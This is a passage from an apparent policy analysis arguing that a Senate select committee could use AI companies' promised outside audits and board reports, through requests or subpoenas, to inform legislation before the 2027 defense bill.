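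The committee could start with the accord. If the companies keep their promises, by early 2027 they will have outside auditors and board committees to receive the auditors' reports. Senators could ask for those reports and, if a company refused, subpoena them. They could then find out whether an auditor was independent, what it had tested and whether the board had acted on its warnings.

Republicans who prefer self-policing should want to know the answers too. If the audits are good, Congress could require them by law without asking much more of the companies that already do them. If they are poor, Hawley would have a stronger case for government testing, and Thune and Cruz would have a harder time defending a lighter approach. The Armed Services Committee usually drafts its defense bill in late spring or early summer, so a select committee would have only about five months to produce findings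 that could affect the 2027 bill.
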